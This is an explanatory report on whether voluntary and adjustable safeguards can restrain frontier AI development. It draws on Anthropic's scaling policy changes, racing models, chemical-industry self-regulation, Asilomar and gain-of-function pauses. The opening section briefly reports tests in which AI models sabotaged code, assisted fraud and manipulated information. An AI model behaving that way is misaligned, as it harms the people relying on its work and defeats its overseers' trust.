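# Whether flexible safeguards can restrain AI development

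## What flexible safeguards are and what they must withstand

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models, promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. No law required the company to make or keep the promise.

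Such promises are flexible safeguards, which are rules meant to limit AI risk that their makers can change quickly, or that leave much to the judgment of those they bind. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have mostly relied on such rules. The main concern has been frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, whose developers themselves describe the dangers in strong terms. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own research found models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests. The company's prospectus for its share sale mentions "existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*). It is fair to ask whether rules so easy to change can restrain an industry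 with such strong reasons to press on.

### From principles to statutes

Lawyers distinguish hard law, the statutes and regulations that a court or agency can enforce, from soft law, the published expectations of conduct that no government can directly enforce. Guidelines, pledges and private standards are soft law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, makes a similar distinction in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), but adds that soft law can sometimes create real obligations. Flexible safeguards include most soft law, as well as statutes that leave the details to an agency, an expert committee or the regulated company.

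The main instruments run roughly from softest to hardest as follows.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Governments, international bodies, companies, professional societies | The body that issued them | Criticism |
| Voluntary promises | Companies, often at a government's request | The company that made the promise | Bad publicity, and perhaps a lawsuit if the promise misled customers |
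| Safety frameworks | The developer of the models | The same developer | Bad publicity, unless a statute makes the framework binding |
| Technical standards | Committees of standards bodies | The same committees, by agreement among many members | Loss of a certificate, a contract or a legal presumption of compliance |
| Codes of practice | Experts whom a regulator convenes, with advice from industry | The regulator and the drafters together | The company must prove in some other way that it obeys the underlying law |
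| Statutes with adjustable details | Legislatures, with agencies filling in the details | The legislature, or the agency for the details | Fines, orders and court cases |

A safety framework is a policy that an AI company devises for its own models and publishes. It states which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter safeguards are supposed to apply, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that older versions of Anthropic's policy matched each capability level with the safety and security measures the company would need to keep the risk acceptable. The promise to pause was the backstop in case those measures were not ready. Anthropic (2026) called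 the policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced the new version.

How binding a rule is and how fast it can change are separate matters. No government can directly enforce a technical standard against a company that ignores it, yet standards change slowly. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, records a complaint from Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, that the international standard on AI risk management took four to five years to write. A company can revise its own framework between products. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. The two cases differ in how many parties have to agree before the text can change.

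The last column of the table also leaves out some consequences of a breach. Marchant's Carnegie Council essay is largely a case for indirect enforcement, in which someone other than a government penalizes those who break a rule. Leading journals will not publish stem-cell research unless the scientists show that they followed the agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores such standards. Once a set of principles has become standard in an industry, a court may hold a company liable for harm caused by disregarding them, so soft law can become binding without legislation. Companies may also follow guidelines because they fear that stricter rules will replace them.

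Marchant acknowledges that guidelines work best when every company has its own reason to follow them, such as making its products work with those of other companies. Some worthwhile AI guidelines would instead reduce profits. For companies to follow these, a journal editor or an insurer has to impose a penalty that outweighs the lost profit, which has become very large for the biggest AI developers.

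### Why rules come late

The usual argument for flexible safeguards starts from the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the rules made for it. A legislature has to notice a danger, agree on a remedy and draft a law, which must then survive challenges in court. Marchant recalled discussions about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, in which some participants insisted that only binding law would be enough. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no statute specific to nanotechnology. Guidelines would at least have given companies something to follow in the meantime, and they could have been revised as the science advanced.

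AI companies make the same argument for their own policies. Anthropic (2026) holds that risk governance in such a fast-moving field should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", meaning matched to the danger, open to revision and suitable for others to copy. This is sensible up to a point, because a company that fixed its thresholds in 2023 would have been guessing about the models of 2026, and some of its guesses would have been poor.

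Slow drafting is only part of the problem. Participants in the discussions behind the ITU report also complained that research on AI safety lags behind research on AI capabilities. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called the science of controlling AI "mostly nonexistent". The difficulty remains even if his view is too pessimistic. If nobody yet knows how to establish that a certain kind of model is safe, a committee could rewrite its requirements every month and still have nothing adequate to require.

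The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper version of the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change its course, but they cannot foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, factories, jobs, habits and investments depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, nobody in 1900 could have predicted what car exhaust would do to a city of ten million, and by 1970 such a city depended too heavily on cars to be rebuilt around something else.

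Both halves apply to AI. Participants in the UN discussions said that even developers are immensely uncertain about its future risks and uses. On the second half, Quillette's *The Innovation Trap*, an opinion essay on the history of inventions, lists "deployment without reversal" among the features that powerful technologies share. The problem is acute when a developer publishes an AI model for anyone to download, because the copies can never be recalled. The essay overstates its case when it counts the spread of nuclear weapons to nine states as a failure of control. Nine is a small number after eighty years, and delay is useful if people spend the time preparing. But the essay's narrower point, that recall is seldom possible, is hard to dispute.

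Collingridge's answer was to keep the technology changeable by preferring designs and decisions that people could reverse once they found a mistake. Flexible safeguards make the rule changeable instead. This is a much weaker remedy, because a regulator or company's ability to tighten a rule overnight is of limited use if the technology has already spread. A rule that is easy to tighten is also normally just as easy to loosen, and the industry has the most money at stake in loosening it when the harms have become visible, which is when tightening matters most.

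### Money and curiosity

The Bank of England estimated that the large cloud companies, which build and rent out the data centres that AI runs on, would more than double their AI-related bond issues in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". This borrowing matters for safeguards because bondholders expect their interest on fixed dates, even if a safety test is running late.

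Anthropic is a telling example of what this means for a single developer because few companies have spoken so openly about the dangers. In October 2026 it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the disclosure that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the same months of 2025, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). It also has about $637 billion of commitments to buy computing power. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) explains that many customers pay by use and haven't committed to stay for years, whereas the computing contracts run for years and require minimum payments however little of the capacity Anthropic uses.

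According to Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. If the company released nothing for six months, it would be selling only models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue. The actual loss would be smaller than this suggests, since older models sell poorly partly because Anthropic itself offers better ones. If every developer stopped at once, most customers would have nothing better to switch to, so Anthropic would lose less than if it stopped alone.

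Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to slow the release of new capabilities, and within weeks the company launched a new model, Opus 5.5, to counter the momentum of its rival OpenAI, Reuters reported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down on its own and wants the whole industry to move together.

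Commercial pressure does not make restraint impossible. Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, which could fund a considerable delay. Fried notes that one of its largest computing contracts, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 with Elon Musk's company SpaceX, allows either side to cancel at 90 days' notice. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, so its directors could lawfully choose a costly delay. A safeguard can counter commercial pressure by making it more expensive to go ahead or, as an agreement among rivals would, less expensive to hold back.

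Curiosity is harder to restrain this way. A researcher who wants to know what a larger model can do finds out when training ends and the first tests come in, before the company has sold anything. Fines and lost sales come later and fall on the company, and they don't undo what the researcher has learned. Once word gets out that something can be done, other laboratories also find it easier to do. Many safeguards apply only when a company releases a model, by which time its researchers have learned most of what they wanted to know. Pause commitments that cover training, as Anthropic's did, are unusual.

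Other penalties do restrain curiosity. The stem-cell journals withhold publication, and with it the recognition of colleagues, which scientists want more than they fear fines. This probably wouldn't work at an AI company, where researchers can announce their results on the company's website, or keep them secret and still draw their salaries. Controlling equipment is more promising, because nobody can satisfy a curiosity about frontier models without an enormous amount of computing power, which somebody has to pay for. The Quillette essay observes that curiosity, profit, rivalry and national security tend to push the same way. At the frontier of AI, curiosity and profit have come to depend on each other, since investors pay for the experiments because the results may sell. A limit on the computing power or budget for a training run would therefore restrain research driven by either motive,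 while a rule about sales would still allow the experiments.

### When a safeguard constrains

A safeguard constrains a developer if it makes the developer give up something it would not otherwise have given up, such as money, time, a product feature or information it would have preferred to keep private. This test is stricter than counting the many policies that developers publish, which would tell us little about restraint. A company that delays a model for a month to finish its protections has accepted a constraint, but a company that only writes down the tests it was already running has not, even if the document is useful to outsiders.

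The "would not otherwise have done" part of the test is hard to apply because nobody can watch the same company act without the rule. The evidence has to be indirect, such as whether conduct changed soon after a rule took effect, whether developers outside its reach behaved differently, and what the company said or did when the rule became inconvenient. Anthropic's share offering is a clear example from outside AI regulation. A private company has no general duty to tell the public about its minimum payments to suppliers or its dependence on a few customers. Anthropic published both because it could not otherwise sell shares to the public in the United States. Securities law made disclosure a condition of something the company wanted, much as the journals do with compliance with stem-cell standards.

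Safeguards fail this test in two main ways, through weakening and bypass. Weakening happens when those entitled to change a safeguard loosen or postpone it. For example, Anthropic publicly amended its own policy to withdraw its pause commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Bypass means avoiding a safeguard whose text is unchanged. In July 2025, for example, Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that providers may follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Meta still had those duties, but it had not promised to meet them in the way the code sets out.

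Flexible rules are meant to be revised, and a revision weakens them only if it lets a developer do something the old text forbade. The same revision can weaken some safeguards and strengthen others. The version of Anthropic's policy that dropped the pause commitment also contains provisions for published risk reports and outside review. Weakening tends to leave a trace because anyone can compare the old text with the new. Bypass leaves the text unchanged, so a reader who looked only at the rules in force would miss it. Making a rule harder to amend can guard against weakening, though it also makes the rule less flexible. It doesn't help against bypass, where the rule has to cover more companies or more of what they do.

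## Self-restraint under competition and curiosity before AI

Chemical manufacturers, molecular biologists and virologists all agreed to limit their own work in some way before AI developers did, and enough time has passed to see the results. This section starts with the theory of racing because it explains how rivals can end up reckless even when they would all prefer to be careful.

### A race in which caution costs speed

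*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

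The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, each losing team gets 1 − e. The number e, which the authors call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

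Suppose that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption all the teams are in the same position, so we can look for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level and no team would want to change its own level alone.

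If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s, the cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which makes the expected cost ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

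se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(ne).

Since s cannot exceed 1, the full answer is s = min(1, μ/(ne)), which agrees with the formula in the paper.

If μ = 2 and e = 1, then with two teams s = 2/2 = 1. Both teams are completely safe, but any increase in enmity would make them start cutting corners. With five teams, s = 2/5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The risk rises even though the three extra teams are no more careless by nature, because each of the five has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose from winning dangerously, while it gains as much speed from cutting corners as before.

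The rest of this example is this report's calculation, not the paper's. If all five teams took full precautions, each would have a one-in-five chance of a safe prize, worth 0.2. In the equilibrium, each can expect only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. All five would be better off with an agreement to be careful, but each could then gain by secretly breaking it.

Suppose someone outside the race imposes a penalty of k(1 − s), which every team pays whether it wins or loses. Cutting safety by ε adds kε to the penalty, so the balance becomes se/μ = 1/n + k. Full safety requires k = e/μ − 1/n, which for five teams is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A team that dropped every precaution would then have to pay a penalty worth 30% of the prize. A smaller penalty produces a proportionally smaller gain in safety. With k = 0.1, s rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%.

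If only the winner pays the penalty, the same reasoning gives k = ne/μ − 1, or 1.5 for five teams. That is more than the prize, so a company that won by taking no precautions could not pay the penalty out of its winnings.

| Teams (μ = 2, e = 1) | Safety level with no penalty | Chance of disaster | Penalty for full safety if every team pays | Penalty for full safety if only the winner pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
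| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.4 | 4 |

In this example, a penalty on every team never has to exceed half the prize, even with a thousand teams, but a penalty on the winner alone has to grow without limit as more teams join. Routine inspection of every laboratory resembles a penalty on every team, while a lawsuit over a released product resembles a penalty on the winner.

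The paper's most surprising result is that teams can become less safe when they know more about their abilities. Its formulas imply that the two teams that were perfectly safe when they knew neither team's ability run a 33% risk of disaster if each learns its own, and a 42% risk if both abilities are public. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to catch up. When abilities are public, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over the second team allows. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in some situations teams should keep their abilities secret, though they concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

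The more recent *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about secrecy because it models developers who can respond to each other over time. Each developer either races or keeps pace with a safety threshold, and learns only after a delay that the other has started racing. Fear of setting off a race deters them from racing first. If the danger of disaster is low enough, no equilibrium sustains joint pacing, however short the delay. If it is high enough, joint pacing can hold however long the delay. In between, it can hold only if developers discover that another is racing within a certain time. The paper mentions having an outside evaluator work inside the company and follow its research, which could plausibly shorten the delay. Joint racing remains an equilibrium in every case, so quick detection can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

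The two results are compatible. A rule that requires "transparency" could make a race worse by publishing how capable each developer is, or it could make developers' promises worth keeping by checking whether each developer keeps them.

### What the model leaves out

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, treat careful development as a collective action problem. They find that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other and all stand to gain a lot from cooperation. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful when others are not, if it gains little by being careless when others are careful, and if everyone loses heavily when no one is careful.

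The race model already contains most of this. A low e means the losers share in the winner's success, and a high μ means cutting corners gives little advantage. The model also includes heavy shared losses, since a disaster leaves every team with nothing, but these don't stop the five teams from racing. It lacks trust, because the teams choose once, without talking, and never meet again, whereas real developers deal with each other for years and can withdraw their cooperation from a rival that cheats.

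The model also assumes that the race ends. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint in AI speculative and think that development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and from clearer regulation. When being first matters less, companies have less reason to skimp on safety. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old, which suggests that a lead is worth a lot at present. But a lead that lasts for months is worth less than the single, final victory in the model, and a company that loses one round can enter the next.

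Customers, courts and regulators are also absent. In most industries they give companies reasons to make safe products, but Askell and colleagues expect these reasons to be weaker in AI, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. They assume companies are driven only by profit so that they can study a bad case, and warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling. Employees who care about what they build may push a company to be more cautious than would maximize its profit.

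Other work supports parts of this account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives its main finding in its title, and that finding fits the prediction that weak teams gamble. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the risk in their experiment fell on the player who took it. An AI company that causes a disaster would harm many people who had no part in the race, so the experiment probably understates the temptation to take risks.

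We can't use such a simple formula to estimate how large any of these effects is in a real industry. For that, we need data on how the members of an industry behaved after they promised to behave better.

### Pledges and planning laws in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little about the bad reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

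It was a very flexible safeguard. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, none of which set a level of pollution. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much. A firm could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves once a year and sent the result, signed by the chief executive, to the association, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

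There were still reasons to hope that it would work. The association held thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could embarrass the laggards. New values might spread among the member companies, and firms could learn from each other how to cut waste more cheaply. But it could also have made things worse, since membership might make a polluting company look respectable and relieve some of the pressure on it.

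To find out, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which American plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, three years before the programme began and seven years after. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the firms belonged to the programme, and 160 did in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

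The firms that joined had more to protect because they were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the others. They also polluted more than expected for their size and sector. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main estimates they improved more slowly by a statistically significant margin. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, but that comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect. These results are too weak to conclude that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they are firmer evidence that it failed to make them better than their competitors.

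Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to impressive progress without mentioning that other firms were making it too. In the firm-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' by about two, and King and Lenox treat the members' increase as no real change. The programme may have helped indirectly by turning public attention towards the firms outside it. Alternatively, members may have reported their early emissions more fully and so looked dirtier at the start than they were. The measures exclude accidents and worker safety, which the codes also covered.

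In the terms of the race model, k was close to zero. The same paper contrasts Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credits with making American reactors much safer. The institute also began as self-regulation, but it covered fewer companies, regulation reduced competition among them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

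The chemical association eventually moved in the same direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Soon afterwards, Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reported that members had to have their management systems verified by outsiders as a condition of membership. So a voluntary code can become stricter after poor results. It helped that outsiders could show the poor results with figures, which they had only because federal law made the plants report them.

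During the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required plants to review their production processes and plan how to reduce the risks from toxic chemicals. Like Responsible Care, these laws set no emissions limits and prescribed no equipment, but they were mandatory for every plant in their scope, including those whose managers would not have volunteered.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants inside and outside these states. Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash report an earlier version of her analysis, in which plants subject to the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

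Coglianese and Nash offer a plausible explanation for why requiring companies to write a plan can reduce pollution, even though they can put almost anything in it. Many plants could save money by wasting less of their chemicals, but finding out how takes staff time, and the expected saving may be too small for managers to bother looking. Once the law makes them look, they will usually make the changes that pay for themselves. Planning also produces information that regulators and neighbours can use to put pressure on a company.

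This success has limits as a model. The plants reported their own emissions, and *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. Planning requirements also work best on improvements that companies would be glad to find. Many of the specialists whose views Coglianese and Nash collected doubted that such rules alone could bring about large investments or changes in business strategy. Softer programmes of the same type are less effective. More than 300 metal-finishing shops joined a voluntary Environmental Protection Agency programme in 1998, and they polluted less than in 1992, but much of the improvement came before the programme existed.

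Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, nevertheless recommend planning duties as the main form of AI regulation. They argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for a regulator to write a fixed rule for each danger, so the law should require every developer to look for the dangers of its own systems, write down how it will deal with them and keep checking. They cite Bennear's result and a fall in foodborne illness after similar rules for food producers, but add that success is "never guaranteed".

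The comparison with AI is fair for finding problems. A developer that has to test for dangerous abilities may discover something it would rather fix. But fixing it may mean delaying a model while rivals sell theirs, which is more like the expensive investments that planning laws did not bring about than a saving on solvents. A planning law for AI would therefore probably need to give regulators some power to reject a bad plan. Coglianese and Crum allow for this by letting regulators approve the plans for riskier systems.

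### What scientists agreed not to find out

Profit explains little about why physicists built the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 an advisory committee to the US Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to develop it. The design at the time was clumsy and might never have worked. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a far better one, and the committee's opposition faded. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He thought the same had happened with the atomic bomb.

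His explanation leaves out the Soviet Union, whose first atomic bomb test in 1949 gave the United States a strong military reason to continue. But it does explain why the scientists' objections weakened when the problem became beautiful and not earlier, when the design was bad but the military reason was just as strong.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen describes working on artificial intelligence in the early 2010s and writing a book about neural networks, then beginning to doubt whether such work was wise. He considered changing careers and even taking the book offline. He writes that this was painful because curiosity and the drive to create were part of who he was. A rule against an experiment requires a researcher like him to give up something that a salary can't replace, yet scientists have sometimes agreed to such rules.

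The best-known case concerns recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not have naturally. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether such bacteria would be dangerous or could escape and spread.

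In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and controlled air flow, and the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The riskiest experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued guidelines based on these ideas that its grant holders had to follow.

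By Berg's later account, scientists around the world observed the moratorium. It probably held for several reasons. It covered only particular experiments and was supposed to last only until a meeting already in preparation. Relatively few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the people most able to do the forbidden experiments had signed the letter, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the method. Anyone who cheated would also have found it hard to publish the result, and an unpublishable result was worth little to an academic biologist.

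A disabled bacterium also let the scientists answer the same questions with less danger, so they only had to wait to satisfy their curiosity. And they had reason to fear stricter rules. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted some of the research within the city. The next year Congress considered bills to regulate the research, though none passed.

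There was little commercial money in the field when the moratorium began. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared. Those guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, although companies generally said they would follow them. Competition soon made the scientists' earlier restraint harder to maintain. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with other groups to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material when they realised the mistake.

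Asilomar's organisers were also lucky that the feared organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than some of them had supposed. The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. The episode is a good example of scientists pausing under uncertainty and then loosening the rules as they learned more, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would have kept to the rules if the danger had proved real and the experiments more rewarding.

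Four decades later the American government paused research that many scientists wanted to continue. In 2011 two teams had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012, planning to wait 60 days, but did not resume it for a year. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and old vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain of function" experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked laboratories with existing or private funding to pause voluntarily.

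The funding pause halted 21 projects at first, though the NIH later exempted ten of them, some because the work seemed necessary to prepare for an epidemic. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review of risky proposals before funding. For three years, researchers who depended on the NIH could not easily satisfy this curiosity, whatever they thought of the policy.

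The pause applied only to federally funded research, so a laboratory abroad or one with a private sponsor could carry on without federal money. The wording also left room for judgment, since someone had to decide what an experiment could "reasonably" be expected to produce. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a bat coronavirus project it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American non-profit. It attached the condition that the work stop if a modified virus grew much faster than the original. Critics and defenders still disagree about whether the decision followed the policy or bypassed it.

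He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went around the rules far more openly. In 2015 an international summit of scientists had declared it irresponsible to edit the genes of an embryo meant for pregnancy until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. There was little medical need, because doctors already had reliable ways to prevent an HIV-positive father from infecting his child.

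Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade such a procedure but attached no clear criminal penalty. He recruited couples and, according to the court that later tried him, used forged ethics documents. Several scientists in the United States knew of his plans and did not report them publicly. The profession's norms were clear, and he knew them well enough to co-write a set of ethical principles for gene editing in embryos, which a journal published in the week of the announcement and later retracted.

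The profession condemned him, and no journal published his results. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and a 2021 change to Chinese criminal law made implanting edited embryos a crime. All of this came after the children were born. Professional disapproval deters people who want the profession's respect and expect to lose it if they go ahead. He appears to have expected admiration, and compared himself to the pioneers of in vitro fertilisation, whom many had condemned before they became famous.

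The technology had also changed. In 1974 a scientist needed rare skills to join two pieces of DNA, and most of the people who had them knew each other. By 2018 the gene-editing tool CRISPR was cheap and thousands of laboratories could use it, so the cooperation of nearly everyone was no longer enough. Frontier AI is so far closer to the 1974 case in that few companies can afford to train the largest models, but it lacks almost all the other conditions that helped the Asilomar restrictions hold.

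### Whether powerful technology can be refused

If competition and curiosity always win in the end, a safeguard can at best change the details of how a technology develops, not the outcome. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, holds a careful version of this view. In a 2015 article he called the main mechanism "military-economic adaptationism": societies that adopt a powerful technology tend to outgrow or defeat those that refuse it, so adopters come to predominate over time, whatever most people wanted.

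In the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, the leading example is Japan. Its rulers had limited the country's technology for centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. Within 15 years Japan had begun to remake itself to catch up, which it had reason to do whether or not anyone there admired the new technology.

Dafoe adds that a social system can counteract attempts to change it. For example, a campaigner who persuades one company to stop may just send its customers to another. He also thinks that discoveries tend to arrive when the things they depend on become cheap. The basic ideas behind neural networks were decades old before computing power made them useful. After that, any of a great many researchers could have found out how well they worked, so removing one inventor would have changed little.

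Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this way of thinking. When they examine how people developed the bicycle or the aeroplane, they find rival designs, dead ends and arguments, and no force called "technology" driving the result. Dafoe accepts that people make the choices, but he argues that these scholars look so closely at single decisions that they can't explain why the long trends are so steady. He still wants people who hope to shape AI to focus their effort where it will have lasting effects, and he supports international governance of the most capable systems.

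Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states and scientists have held back from promising technologies more often than people assume. These cases are easy to overlook because a weapon that nobody built leaves no physical remains, and few books are written about it. Anyone who lists important technologies from memory will list the ones that exist, so it will seem that all the important ones were built.

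AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which people gave up something valuable for safety or ethical reasons. Its co-founder Katja Grace lists many in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), including human cloning, geoengineering, genetically modified foods and much medical research. Several rich countries stopped building nuclear reactors, although few products are as useful as electricity. Vaccine researchers rarely deliberately infect volunteers to speed up trials, even when the delay means more people die. Grace argues that people showed this restraint despite curiosity and financial incentives to go ahead. She does not claim that all of it was wise, and some of it probably wasn't.

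The two sides are partly answering different questions. Dafoe's argument is strongest for technologies that decide wars or make whole economies grow faster, and over periods long enough for countries that refuse them to fall behind. Most of the items on Grace's list are not like that. A country without human cloning loses nothing to a neighbour that has it. Germany's electricity became more expensive and dirtier after it closed its nuclear power stations, but the closures did not lead to its conquest. Delay and partial refusal also matter a great deal in safety policy, and an argument about where the world ends up after a century is of little use in assessing them.

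Weapons are the hardest test of self-restraint because the pressure to compete is greatest there. Sweden worked on an atomic bomb for years and gave it up in the 1960s. The United States abandoned its biological weapons in 1969 and in 1972 signed the treaty banning them. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could gain a good reputation by signing and still keep its weapons, much as a polluting chemical company could benefit from the reputation of Responsible Care.

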